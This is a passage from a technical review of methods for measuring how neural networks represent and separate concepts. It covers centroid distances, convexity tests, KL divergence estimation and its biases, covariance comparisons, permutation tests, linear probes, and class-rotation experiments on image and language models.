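To judge whether a ρ of 0.89 could be due to chance, you shuffle the names of the concepts in one matrix and calculate ρ again. Shuffling the six distances separately would be wrong because they aren't independent. Moving the cats, for example, changes three of them at once. Four concepts have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match would turn up by chance in 1 shuffle out of 24, whereas ten concepts have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

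Three concepts give only three pairs to compare, so the test is weak. Ponde and colleagues found that cats and dogs were the closest pair in both networks, but in each network this would happen one time in three if the order were random. The two networks are also not independent tests, because both learned from ImageNet. The result is what we would expect from a network with relational order, but a matrix of 20 or 30 concepts would be much better evidence.

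The second matrix can also come from a word hierarchy such as WordNet, from which ImageNet takes its labels. The distance between two concepts is then the number of steps between them in the tree. This method doesn't require anyone to collect ratings, but many pairs get the same distance, and the tree may not match what people see. A biological hierarchy puts whales closer to bats than to sharks, while an image network could sensibly put them closer to sharks.

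A third option is to ask people to pick the odd one out of three images and check how often the network's vectors give the same answer. The network's odd one out is the image left after pairing the two with the most similar vectors. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of behavioural data to study vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

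The choice of distance for the network's matrix also matters. As the derivation showed, the average squared distance between examples of two concepts is D² + v₁ + v₂, so a scattered concept appears far from every other concept. If the dogs in the made-up layer had a variance of 100, the average squared distance from cats would be 110 to dogs and 102 to cars. Cars would appear closer to cats than dogs do, even though no centroid had moved. Distances between centroids don't depend on scatter, so they are the better choice when the matrix includes an unseen category such as rangoli, whose examples are likely to be scattered.

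### When one centroid is not enough

Measures based on centroids can also miss separation that exists. Suppose that half the photographs of cars are close-ups with vectors near (−6, 0), and the other half show distant cars with vectors near (6, 0). The centroid of the cars is at (0, 0), where there are no cars. If the photographs of buses all lie near (0, 0), the two centroids coincide. The ratio of squared distances is then 1.0 and the CDNV is infinite. Both values normally indicate no separation, but every bus is about 6 units from the nearest car.

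Mikriukov and colleagues found this kind of split in real networks. Earlier methods learn one vector for a whole concept. The vector has a weight for each channel of a layer, and each channel is a map of where in the image some feature is active. Training sets the weights so that the weighted sum of the maps picks out the concept's outline in as many images as possible. Mikriukov and colleagues report that training on as few as 50 to 100 images is enough to average out the smaller sub-concepts.

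Their alternative is to learn a separate vector for each image, called a local concept embedding, which only has to distinguish the car in that photograph from its background. They then group the vectors by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every vector on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. For "car", this produced groups of nearby, mid-distance and distant cars in several networks. The average of each group can replace the single centroid, so that distances are measured separately for each group. Clustering the vectors of several concepts together also shows where the concepts mix, as cars, buses and trucks did in an early layer of one object detector.

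This method needs an outline of the object in every image, which most datasets lack. The vectors also depend on the background, because the features that distinguish a cat from a sofa may not be the ones that distinguish it from a dog. Mikriukov and colleagues consider this useful for finding background bias, but it means that similar vectors may share a setting rather than a kind of car. The number of groups also depends partly on judgement, because the researchers chose by hand where to cut the hierarchy for the three groups of cars.

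A simpler check is to cluster each concept's examples by their activation vectors, see whether the same groups appear in two random halves of the data, and, if they do, measure the distances group by group.

### Does the path between two cats stay among cats?

Researchers can test a concept's shape without relying on its centroid by checking whether the region it occupies is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural human concepts form convex regions. This would help explain how people generalise, because anything that lies between two known cats would also be a cat.

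Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into two tests in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. For the first, they take two examples that the model assigns to the same class and read their vectors at some layer. They place ten evenly spaced points on the line between the two vectors, pass each point through the remaining layers, and count how many the model still assigns to that class. The score for the class is the average over many pairs.

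The second test uses a path through the data instead of a straight line. It connects every example to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest route through these connections from one member of a class to another. The score is the share of examples along the route that belong to the same class. A direct connection scores 1, and a pair with no route between them scores 0. With random labels, the average score is about one divided by the number of classes. The test needs plenty of data, because when there are few examples, the ten nearest neighbours may be far away.

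Both tests would detect the split cars, since a path from the close-ups to the distant cars runs through the buses. But they use the classes that the model predicts rather than the true ones, so a model that consistently mistakes wolves for huskies could still get a high score. The straight-line test is also pointless at the last layer, because the final step of a classifier can only draw flat boundaries, and Tětková and colleagues prove that the regions between such boundaries are always convex.

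They applied the tests to images, text, speech, movement data and pictures of blood cells. Scores were well above chance throughout and generally rose after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. A class's convexity before fine-tuning correlated weakly with how well the models recognised it afterwards (0.24 for the straight-line test and 0.22 for the other).

Tětková and colleagues call this a strong association, but correlations of that size account for only about 5% or 6% of the differences between classes. The calculation also seems to combine classes from all five kinds of data, although they warn that scores from different kinds are not directly comparable. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, reports that the work later appeared in *Nature Communications*. Busch (2025), in *Inside an AI mind*, goes further, writing that more convex networks "almost always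 performed better" after fine-tuning. The correlations in the 2023 preprint don't support that, because they are weak and compare classes rather than whole networks, so they can't be used to choose between two networks.

Dorszewski and colleagues found that convexity also correlates with agreement between networks and people, in vision transformers both before and after fine-tuning. This correlation links the shape of individual concepts to how concepts are arranged relative to each other, but doesn't establish whether one causes the other.

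### What a PCA plot can show

Papers on representations often include a plot in which each dot is an example, coloured by its concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A PCA plot shows the first two or three of these and leaves out the rest.

A PCA plot leaves out some directions, and leaving out directions can't move points farther apart. If two groups have a clear gap between them in the plot, they have at least as large a gap in the full space. PCA also doesn't use the labels, so it can't fit its directions to the groups. The two distinct clusters in Ponde and colleagues' plots of computer science and Shakespeare are therefore good evidence that the two sets of sentences differ, though the plots don't show why.

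Overlap in a plot is much weaker evidence, because the plot can hide the unit that separates the concepts. If the centroids of the two concepts with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 differ by 2 in the second unit, the total variance is 4 in the first unit and only 1.25 in the second. A plot of the first principal component would then show only the first unit, where the concepts overlap completely.

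The CDNV roughly indicates how likely a plot is to show the separation between two concepts. If the concepts have equally many examples, the gap between their centroids accounts for 1/(4 × CDNV + 1) of the total variance. That is about 17% for computer science and Shakespeare, enough to have a good chance of appearing in a plot, and about 0.6% for hateful and non-hateful tweets. The plots of the tweets show complete overlap, but they would probably look much the same if there were a small, consistent difference, so they add little evidence beyond the ratio of 1.012.

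t-SNE, another plotting method, is designed to keep neighbours together and can stretch or squeeze the distances between groups, so a gap in the plot may not exist in the full space. It can also hide structure. Tětková and colleagues used it to plot the last layer of an image model before fine-tuning. The classes there are provably convex, but the plot barely showed this.

Plotting the examples along the line between the two centroids can reveal a difference that PCA would miss. The centroids must be computed from examples that are not in the plot. Otherwise, two random samples of 100 from a single cloud spread evenly over 2,880 dimensions would appear more than seven standard deviations apart.

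## Measuring separation by distribution

Two concepts can have the same centroid but differ in how activation varies around it. A single distance also doesn't show which units account for a difference. Ponde and colleagues therefore compare whole patterns of activation as well, using one method for image networks and several for language models.

### The activation blueprint

An activation blueprint is a concept's centroid rescaled to sum to one. To make one for cats, you divide every number in the cats' centroid by the total, so that each number is one unit's share of the activity. You rescale a single photograph's vector in the same way and compare the two by KL divergence:

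KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / bᵢ)

Here pᵢ is unit i's share in the photograph and bᵢ is its share in the blueprint.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the blueprint for cats is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). One photograph has the shares (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The first neuron contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6), or −0.091, the second contributes 0.115, and the third contributes nothing because its share matches the blueprint. These add up to a divergence of about 0.024. A photograph with the shares (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) has a divergence of about 0.90, because the first and third neurons' shares are swapped.

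A low average divergence between a concept's images and their own blueprint indicates coherence. Comparing the images with other concepts' blueprints tests relational order. Each image contributes to its own concept's blueprint, which lowers its divergence from that blueprint by roughly 2% when there are 100 images. Leaving each image out of the blueprint when measuring its divergence removes this advantage.

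The direction of the comparison matters more, though swapping the photograph and the blueprint in the first example only changes the result from 0.024 to 0.023. If a neuron is silent in the photograph and active in the blueprint, it contributes zero in the original direction but makes the divergence infinite when the two are swapped. The original direction also gives an infinite result if a dog photograph activates a neuron that no cat photograph activated.

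The method requires non-negative activations because a share of activity can't be negative. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 meet this condition because the function before their last averaging step sets negative values to zero, but the final layers of language models contain both positive and negative values. Adding a constant to every neuron's activation would remove the negative values, but it would also change the divergence. For example, the activations (6, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 6) have a divergence of 0.90. Adding 10 to each number reduces the divergence to 0.05, although the differences between the neurons stay the same.

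Rescaling discards overall magnitude. The vectors (6, 3, 1) and (60, 30, 10) have identical shares, so the blueprint doesn't show whether a response was faint or strong. Magnitude still affects the blueprint, because the images are averaged before rescaling, and an image with the second vector counts ten times as much as an image with the first. Rescaling every image before averaging avoids this.

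### Prior activation distributions

Meegahapola, Kaplan and colleagues (2019) described a precursor to the blueprint in *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)*. They ran a trained classifier on its training images, recorded how strongly each hidden unit responded to each class, and rescaled the class averages. To classify a new image, they measured its KL divergence from each average and chose the class with the lowest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this nearly matched one network's own accuracy (88.1% against 88.2%) but fell short of another's (84.1% against 89.3%).

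They also used the divergence to reject unfamiliar images. With a divergence cut-off of 0.65, a network trained on handwritten digits rejected 98% of clothing pictures, compared with 80% when it rejected images with confidence below 95%. However, the divergence rule also rejected 15% of ordinary digits, while the confidence rule rejected 0.7%. A stricter confidence rule would have caught more clothing too, so we can't tell from these figures which signal is better. Meegahapola and colleagues recommend rejecting an image only if it fails both tests, but this caught 79% of the clothing, no better than confidence alone.

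Meegahapola and colleagues built their class averages only from images that the network classified correctly. This excludes the most unusual cat images and makes the cat category look more coherent. An ImageNet classifier has no correct label for rangoli, so rangoli images can't be filtered this way, and a fair comparison between trained and unseen categories has to omit the filter for both.

### One histogram per neuron

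For language models, Ponde and colleagues measure separation one neuron at a time. They divide the range of a neuron's activations into 50 bins and count how many of the 100 computer science sentences and how many of the 100 Shakespeare sentences fall into each. They convert the counts into shares, compute the KL divergence between the two histograms, and average the result over the layer's neurons.

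Negative activations are not a problem here, because the shares are now of sentences. The method can also find differences that centroids miss. In the earlier example, the cars lay on either side of the buses and had the same centroid as them, but the two groups' histograms would not overlap at all.

This method is weak because 100 sentences in 50 bins average only two per bin. If a neuron's activations fall evenly across the bins, one sample might have four sentences in a bin where another sample from the same concept has one. These chance differences raise the KL divergence. Because KL divergence can't be negative, chance differences in one neuron don't cancel those in another, and averaging over 2,880 neurons gives a stable number that is too high.

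Empty bins cause a worse problem. The chance that none of the 100 sentences falls into a given bin is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so each histogram will have six or seven empty bins on average. If a bin is empty in the second histogram but occupied in the first, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) proved in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that the unadjusted estimate has infinite bias for this reason.

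The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small amount to every bin. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) describes the oldest version, which adds one example to each bin. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) also covers a version that adds half an example. Programmers often add a tiny constant such as 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid the error message. The choice has a large effect, which the table shows for a neuron whose activations fall evenly across 50 bins. It gives the average divergence between two samples of 100 from the same concept, for which the true divergence is zero.

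| What you add to every bin of both histograms | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| One example | 0.23 |
| Half an example | 0.35 |
| 10⁻¹⁰, added to the share | 2.8 |

Adding more invented examples also hides real differences. With one added to each bin, they make up 50 of the 150 examples in each smoothed histogram.

Ponde and colleagues' published formula contains no smoothing. Their divergences are finite, so their code presumably fills the empty bins or skips them. Anyone comparing new values with theirs should check the code first, because skipping would drop the bins where the two concepts differ most.

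### Fewer bins and a fair baseline

The same problem arises in credit scoring, where banks check whether their customers have changed by adding the KL divergences in both directions. *Metric Hub* (2026) lists this sum as the population stability index. A common rule treats an index of 0.25 as a substantial change. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) object that the index expected by chance rises with the number of bins and falls with the number of customers. With one example added to each bin, two samples of the same concept in the table above would have an average index of 0.45, which the rule would wrongly treat as a substantial change.

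The Miller–Madow rule roughly indicates how many bins a sample can support. It estimates the sampling error of one histogram as (K − 1)/(2n), where K is the number of occupied bins and n the number of examples. Comparing two histograms roughly doubles the error. With 100 examples in each histogram, the doubled error is 0.49 for 50 bins and 0.04 for 5. *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) criticises the rule as crude because it ignores how evenly the examples fill the bins. The rule is least reliable when most bins hold only one or two examples.

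Bu and colleagues likewise found that their smoothed estimate is reliable only with large samples. The first concept's sample must be much larger than the number of bins. The second's must be much larger than the number of bins multiplied by the largest ratio, in any bin, of the first concept's share to the second's. If that ratio is ten, 50 bins require far more than 500 examples of the second concept. By contrast, *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* analysed brain activity using three bins with at least nine observations in each, and found similar patterns with five, seven and nine bins.

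Another option is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each histogram with the average of the two. The average is above zero wherever either histogram is, so the result is always finite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that this divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas one thinly filled bin can dominate the KL divergence. Sampling noise still pushes the Jensen–Shannon divergence above zero when the underlying distributions are identical.

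The random split described earlier shows how much of a measured divergence is noise, as long as the halves match the concepts in the main comparison in sample size, bin edges and smoothing. If the main comparison gives 0.40 and the random halves give 0.38, nearly all of the measured divergence is noise.

Subtracting the separation measured on shuffled sentences from the original measurement can remove too much. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* (Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv, 2022) tested a similar correction on simulated brain cells that responded to a mouse's position. The cells appeared to carry information even when the positions were shuffled. After this false information was subtracted, the estimate from 20 minutes of data was only 86% of the true value. The correction was too large because the shuffled activity covered more positions than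 the real activity, which increased its error. Shuffling sentences between two concepts can have the same effect, because a mixture usually fills more bins than either concept does.

Sheintuch and colleagues also describe measuring at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample. This can fail completely when the bins are nearly empty. If you add one example to each of 50 bins, two samples of the same concept have an average divergence of 0.23, whether each sample has 50 sentences or 100. Because the divergence doesn't fall as the samples grow, it looks like a real difference.

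### Which neurons vary together

Separate histograms also miss patterns that involve several neurons. Suppose two neurons' activations tend to rise together for one concept, while for another concept one rises as the other falls. Each neuron may still have the same histogram for both concepts.

d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, avoids this by sorting whole vectors into bins. A self-organising map is a grid of cells in which similar vectors land in the same or neighbouring cells. Of the measures he tried, the KL divergence between a concept's distribution over the grid and that of the whole dataset was a suitable way to locate concepts such as "realist painter".

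Ponde and colleagues compare covariance matrices instead. The Frobenius norm measures a matrix's size: you square every entry, add the squares and take the square root. To compare two concepts, you subtract one covariance matrix from the other and measure the size of what remains. Dividing by the average size of the two original matrices makes the result independent of the layer's units of measurement:

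F = ‖S₁ − S₂‖ / [½(‖S₁‖ + ‖S₂‖)]

If both neurons in the example have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8 for one concept and −0.8 for the other, the difference between the two covariance matrices has a size of 2.26 and each matrix has a size of 1.81. F is therefore 1.25, although the two concepts have identical centroids and histograms.

F depends mostly on the neurons with the largest variance, because it squares the entries. If one neuron's variance of 2,500 changes by 10%, that adds 62,500 to the sum of squares. If the variances of 2,879 other neurons all double from 1 to 2, together they add only 2,879. The measurement is therefore worth repeating after dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation across all the concepts.

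F is also very unreliable with small samples. If two neurons vary independently with a variance of 1, their true covariance is zero, but an estimate from 100 examples will typically be off by about 0.1. The covariance matrix for GPT-OSS-20B's final layer has about 8.3 million entries off the diagonal. Squaring and adding that many errors of 0.1 gives about 83,000, while the true variances on the diagonal contribute only 2,880.

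For bell-shaped clouds, the value of F to expect from two samples of one class is roughly

F ≈ √[2(r + 1) / (n + r)]

where n is the number of examples in each sample and r is the effective number of directions in which the class varies. If the variance is spread evenly over all 2,880 directions, 100 examples give an F of 1.39. Real activations usually vary mainly in a few directions, but even with an r of 10, the expected value is 0.45. Ponde and colleagues' values for the two sets of tweets are close to this, at 0.42 and 0.49. With 10,000 examples, it would be 0.05.

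Statisticians have developed estimates without this bias. *Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) builds a test on the squared Frobenius difference for data with far more dimensions than examples. *Two-Sample Covariance Inference in High-Dimensional Elliptical Models* (2025) splits the squared difference into three terms and estimates each without bias, so the total averages zero when the true matrices are equal. One way to avoid the bias is to multiply two estimates of a covariance, made from different examples, instead of squaring one estimate, because the errors in the two are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign. *An F-Type Normal-Reference Calibration for High-Dimensional Covariance Testing* (2026) divides the squared difference by an estimate of what chance alone would produce, so values near 1 indicate no difference.

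### Splitting a difference into position and shape

The Gaussian KL divergence combines centroids and covariances in one number. It treats each concept as a bell-shaped cloud and adds two parts:

mean part = ½ (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ S₂⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)

covariance part = ½ [tr(S₂⁻¹S₁) − k + ln(det S₂ / det S₁)]

Here, m₁ and m₂ are the centroids, k is the number of dimensions, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and det is its determinant, which grows with the volume of the cloud. The mean part is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the centroids, using the second concept's covariance. The covariance part is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal.

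For a single neuron, the first concept might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The mean part is then 0.50 and the covariance part 0.32, so covariance accounts for 39% of the total. Swapping the concepts changes the parts to 2.00 and 0.81 and lowers covariance's share to 29%, so the percentage is hard to interpret unless the direction of the comparison is known.

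The bell shape is also an assumption, and Meegahapola and colleagues found that activations of single units often had other shapes. As with Mahalanobis distance, researchers must first regularise the covariance matrix or reduce the number of dimensions.

Even then, sampling noise goes mostly into the covariance part. In 20 dimensions, there are 20 averages to estimate but 210 variances and covariances. Two samples of 100 from the same bell-shaped class will have, on average, a mean part of about 0.25 and a covariance part of about 2.7, although both should be zero. Covariance then makes up 91% of the measured difference. The share is about 85% in 10 dimensions and about 96% in 50.

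A high share is therefore weak evidence that a model distinguishes two concepts by the shape of their clouds. As concepts become more alike, the real difference shrinks but the noise remains, so the share moves towards the level that noise alone produces. Ponde and colleagues report a share of 93–94% for the tweets, which noise alone would produce in about 25 to 30 dimensions without regularisation.

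### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test takes the noise into account without a formula for it. For hateful and non-hateful tweets, it works as follows:

1. Compute F for the two real groups of 100.
2. Put all 200 vectors together and divide them at random into two new groups of 100.
3. Compute F for these groups, and repeat the shuffle 1,000 times.
4. Count how many shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,001. The result is the p-value.

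The shuffled groups have the same size and number of dimensions as the real ones, so F is inflated for them as well. An F of 0.45 is unremarkable if most of the shuffled values lie between 0.40 and 0.50. If 24 of 1,000 shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 25/1,001, or about 0.025. Another 1,000 shuffles of the same data could easily give 0.02 or 0.03.

Subtracting each concept's own centroid before shuffling is essential. Otherwise, if the centroids differ, each shuffled group mixes the two concepts, and the gap between the centroids adds variance that neither concept has on its own. Shuffling also requires independent examples. If one person wrote twenty of the tweets, chance differences will look rarer than they are.

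A small p-value means that random labels would rarely produce such a large difference, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare two samples of 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.0015, so a bank would reject the hypothesis that nothing had changed, but hardly anyone would call the change important. The effect size they propose, which doesn't depend on the number of customers, is 0.01, well below their threshold of 0.1.

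With 1,000 shuffles, the p-value also can't be lower than about 0.001. Two pairs of topics may both reach this limit even if the topics in one pair are much farther apart than those in the other. A large p-value may only mean that 100 examples are too few. Reporting the real F beside the range of F values from the shuffles is more informative.

A p-value also doesn't indicate whether a classifier could use the difference. For the two neurons with covariances of 0.8 and −0.8, enough examples would make the p-value as small as the number of shuffles allows. But if both clouds are bell-shaped, the best straight line sorts only about 62% of new examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule that checks whether both neurons are on the same side of their averages gets about 80% right.

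## Testing whether a classifier can tell the concepts apart

Distances and histograms describe how the examples of two concepts are arranged in a layer. To test whether that arrangement is enough to sort the examples by concept, you can train a simple classifier on the activation vectors and count its mistakes on new ones. The result can differ greatly from what the separability ratio suggests.

### One ratio, two accuracies

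Ponde and colleagues report a cosine ratio of 1.012 for hateful and non-hateful tweets. A ratio this close to 1 can mean that the two concepts overlap almost completely, but that depends on how many dimensions the variation within each concept fills.

We assume two round, bell-shaped clouds that both have standard deviation σ in each of k directions and don't vary in any other. The gap between their centroids lies within those k directions. We also assume that 1.012 is the true ratio, with no sampling error, and treat it as a ratio of squared distances, as in the earlier conversion to CDNV.

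1. The within-class variance of each cloud is kσ², because the variances in the k directions add up.
2. The ratio is 1 + gap² / (2kσ²). Setting this to 1.012 gives gap² = 0.024kσ².
3. The gap is therefore √(0.024k) standard deviations. That is 8.3 if the clouds fill 2,880 dimensions and 0.69 if they fill 20.
4. The best linear boundary lies halfway between the centroids. An example falls on the wrong side only if it strays from its centroid by more than half the gap in that direction, which is 4.16 or 0.35 standard deviations.
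5. For a bell curve, the share of examples on the right side is 99.998% in the first case and 64% in the second.

The same ratio can occur with nearly perfect classification or with accuracy not far above guessing. As with the directional CDNV, the variation that matters is along the line joining the centroids. It makes up 1/2,880 of the variance in the first case and 1/20 in the second.

Real activations don't vary equally in every direction, and most of their variance is usually in a few, so neither figure is a prediction for the tweets. Counting dimensions won't give you a prediction either, because 100 examples vary in at most 99 directions, however many the concept fills, so it's easier to run the classifier.

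A concept can also form clear clusters that a linear classifier can't separate from another concept. In the earlier example, half of the cars lay near (−6, 0), the other half near (6, 0), and the buses in between. Any straight line that keeps the buses on one side also leaves half of the cars on that side, so with equal numbers of cars and buses, a linear classifier can't get more than 75% right. A classifier that labels each vehicle by its nearest neighbours would make no mistakes.

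### Two simple classifiers

A linear probe gives every unit in the layer a weight. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training sets the weights and threshold using labelled examples, while the network stays frozen. A common training method finds the boundary with the largest margin, the distance to the closest example on either side.

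A nearest-centroid classifier is trained only by averaging each concept's examples to get a centroid. It assigns a new example to the concept whose centroid is closer. Its boundary is flat, like a linear probe's, but always lies at right angles to the line joining the centroids. A probe can tilt its boundary to rely less on directions in which examples of the same concept vary a lot.

Suppose each of two concepts has a standard deviation of 2 in one unit and 0.5 in another, with centroids at (0, 0) and (2, 1). The nearest-centroid classifier weights the first unit twice as heavily as the second, because the centroids are twice as far apart there, and it classifies about 73% of new examples correctly. The best linear probe classifies about 87% correctly. It weights the second unit eight times as heavily as the first, because each concept varies much less in it.

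The difference is often smaller in practice. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) compared trained linear classifiers with centroids on held-out examples from 36 networks. The trained classifiers were ahead by an average of 4.7 percentage points for image networks and 6.3 for language models that read from left to right. The gap was only 1.6 points for ResNet-50, one of the networks that Ponde and colleagues studied, but it averaged 12.1 points for BERT and similar models, where the two methods also agreed less about which classes were difficult. BERT's activations evidently contain usable information that the centroids miss, but the paper does not establish what it is.

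### Testing on held-out examples

A flat boundary can almost always separate 200 sentences in 2,880 dimensions, however they are labeled, so a probe's accuracy on its own training examples is not evidence that the concepts are separate. The nearest-centroid classifier seems safer because the centroids determine its boundary. Avidan and colleagues point out that it performs near chance on shuffled labels, and that testing it on the same examples used to compute the centroids makes a negligible difference in large samples.

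In small samples the difference can be very large. Suppose two sets of 100 examples come from a single round cloud in 2,880 dimensions, so there is no real difference between them. The classifier still gets about 99.99% right if each example counts toward its own set's centroid, because the example pulls that centroid slightly toward itself. In 20 dimensions it gets about 62%, nearly the same as the 64% that a real difference produced above. Avidan and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving each example out of its own set's centroid when they classify it.

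For a probe, the usual method is cross-validation. You divide the examples into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until every example has been tested once. With 200 tweets, this gives 200 test results instead of the 40 from a single split. An accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points on 40 tweets and roughly 3.4 on 200, so a single split could barely distinguish it from guessing. All the tweets by one person should go in the same part, because otherwise the probe can learn to recognise the writer.

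### A probe may learn something else

Held-out testing doesn't show whether a probe has learned the concept or a feature that accompanies it in both the training and test examples, such as the snow that appeared with the wolves in Freiesleben's example. A probe for "wolf" can rely on the snow even if the network being probed represents wolves well.

Saleknia and Sabokrou's results on image sources suggested that probes may be more exposed to this than distances. Training a probe amounts to searching for any direction that predicts the label, so if hateful tweets in a sample tend to be shorter, or mention one candidate more often, a probe may classify them by length or by that candidate's name.

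The best check is still to use test examples that separate the two features, such as wolves on grass. If you can't collect any, you can measure how well the suspected feature predicts the labels by itself. A probe with 70% accuracy adds little if tweet length alone gives 68%.

Even if a probe reads the right feature, that doesn't show that the network uses it. Freiesleben says that a network represents a concept only if it also uses the feature.

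### Rotating the variation within each class

Avidan and colleagues changed the arrangement of activations directly to find out which part of it causes classification errors. They used the largest version of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, and the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The network turned each image into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Their classifier chose the class whose centroid was closest in direction to that vector, which is nearly the same as choosing the nearest centroid. It was right 85.5% of the time.

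They then rotated each class around its own centroid:

1. Subtract the class's centroid from each of its examples, which leaves the example's deviation from the average.
2. Rotate all the deviations in the class together, in a random direction. Each class gets a different rotation.
3. Add the centroid back.

The centroids, the spread of each class and the distances between examples in the same class do not change. The CDNV of every pair of classes and the ratio of squared distances are also unchanged, but accuracy rose to 100%.

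The errors therefore came from the direction of the variation. Images of leopards differ in many ways, and some of those differences point towards the centroid of the jaguars or the cheetahs. After the rotation, the leopard images vary just as much but rarely towards another animal's centroid, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the direction of any given centroid.

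The size of the effect follows from a simplified version of Avidan and colleagues' formula, with one rival and bell-shaped variation. The average leopard's score for "leopard" exceeds its score for the rival by this many standard deviations:

z = (1 − g) / [R √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)]

- R is the class's radius, the square root of its within-class variance divided by the length of its centroid.
- g is the cosine similarity of the two centroids.
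- s₁² and s₂² are the shares of the class's variance that lie along its own centroid and along the rival's.
- ρ is the correlation between the variation in those two directions.

For DINOv3, averaging over all classes and their hardest rivals gives R = 1.50, g = 0.289, s₁ = 0.241, s₂ = 0.120 and ρ = 0.038. With these values, z is about 1.8, so an average class would beat its hardest rival about 96% of the time, but it must also beat its other rivals. Only about 1.4% of the variance lies towards the hardest rival, but that is about 60 times the share expected in a random direction. After the rotation, s₁ and s₂ both fall to about 0.016, z rises above 20, and errors disappear.

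In the original data, classes with more spread (a larger radius) tended to have lower accuracy, but spread leaves much of the difference in accuracy unexplained. Among 89 classes with a radius between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. If the variation were random, accuracies at one radius would differ by only 1–3 percentage points, and accuracy would not begin to fall until the radius reached about 20, whereas the largest radius in the data was 4.3.

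Each class had few strong rivals. For each of the roughly 1,300 images in a class, Avidan and colleagues recorded which wrong class scored highest. On average, the same wrong class scored highest for more than half of the images, and about 14 wrong classes covered 90% of them. Accuracy for a class when the only alternatives were its six strongest rivals was within 3% of its accuracy against all 999 other classes.

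The rivals of "leopard" are mostly other big cats, as you'd expect from relational order. But those of "king crab" include "plate", and those of "flute" include "stage", so some of the variation that causes errors reflects which things tend to be photographed together. Choosing rivals by the direction of a class's variation also predicted accuracy better than choosing the classes with the closest centroids, so a matrix of distances between centroids is not the best guide to which concepts a classifier will confuse.

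Avidan and colleagues also showed that some variation is useful. When they stretched every deviation from the centroids without limit, so that the centroids no longer mattered, accuracy fell to 39.2%, still far above the chance level of 0.1%. In 93% of classes, the examples varied more along their own class's centroid than along any other class's. Accuracy averaged 87.4% in those classes and 60.1% in the rest.

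The full theory predicts each class's accuracy from these measurements, and for DINOv3 the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual accuracies. The predictions were too high at first, because real activations have more extreme values than a bell curve. Avidan and colleagues corrected this by multiplying every radius by 1.316. They chose that factor to fit the accuracies they were predicting, which weakens the evidence a little, but a single factor can't explain why the theory gets the differences among 1,000 classes right.

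The network could not achieve the 100% accuracy itself, because each class needs its own rotation and you have to know an image's class before you can rotate it. The rotation therefore adds information about the labels, and it would separate even two identical vectors if their labels differed. The experiment locates the source of the errors but does not show how to remove them from a real classifier.

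### The same test with words

Avidan and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They used TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic children's stories, and treated 320 common words as classes, with forms of the same word, such as "say" and "said", counted as one class. For models that read from left to right, they took the vector of the token just before the word and tested whether it revealed the next word. For BERT and similar models, they hid the word and used the vector at its position.

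| Model | Accuracy before rotation | Accuracy after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 71.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0% | 100% |

The competition was less concentrated than in image networks. It took about 34 rivals to cover 90% of the examples in Qwen3-8B, out of only 319. The rivals often made sense, as with "food" and "delicious" for "cookie". Many of the errors are unavoidable, because a story that has reached "she ate a" could continue with several words. The classes are words the model has to predict, whereas Ponde and colleagues compare the topics of whole sentences, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how well a probe would separate topics.

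Comparing models of different sizes is more relevant to conceptual separation. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 41% to 57%, while the average radius grew from 1.98 to 2.20. The larger models' classes were more spread out relative to their centroids but easier to tell apart. A smaller share of the variation lay in the direction of the hardest rival class, and that class's centroid was less similar to the class's own. Ranking the two models by coherence alone would have wrongly placed the smallest above the largest.

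### Learning a concept from a few examples

The classifiers so far have had plenty of examples to estimate the centroids from. With only five, errors in the centroids become a serious problem. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) explains a theory of this situation that Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky published in 2022. A trained network converts a few pictures each of two unfamiliar animals, such as coatis and numbats, into vectors. A nearest-centroid classifier averages the vectors for each animal and assigns each new picture to the animal whose average is closest.

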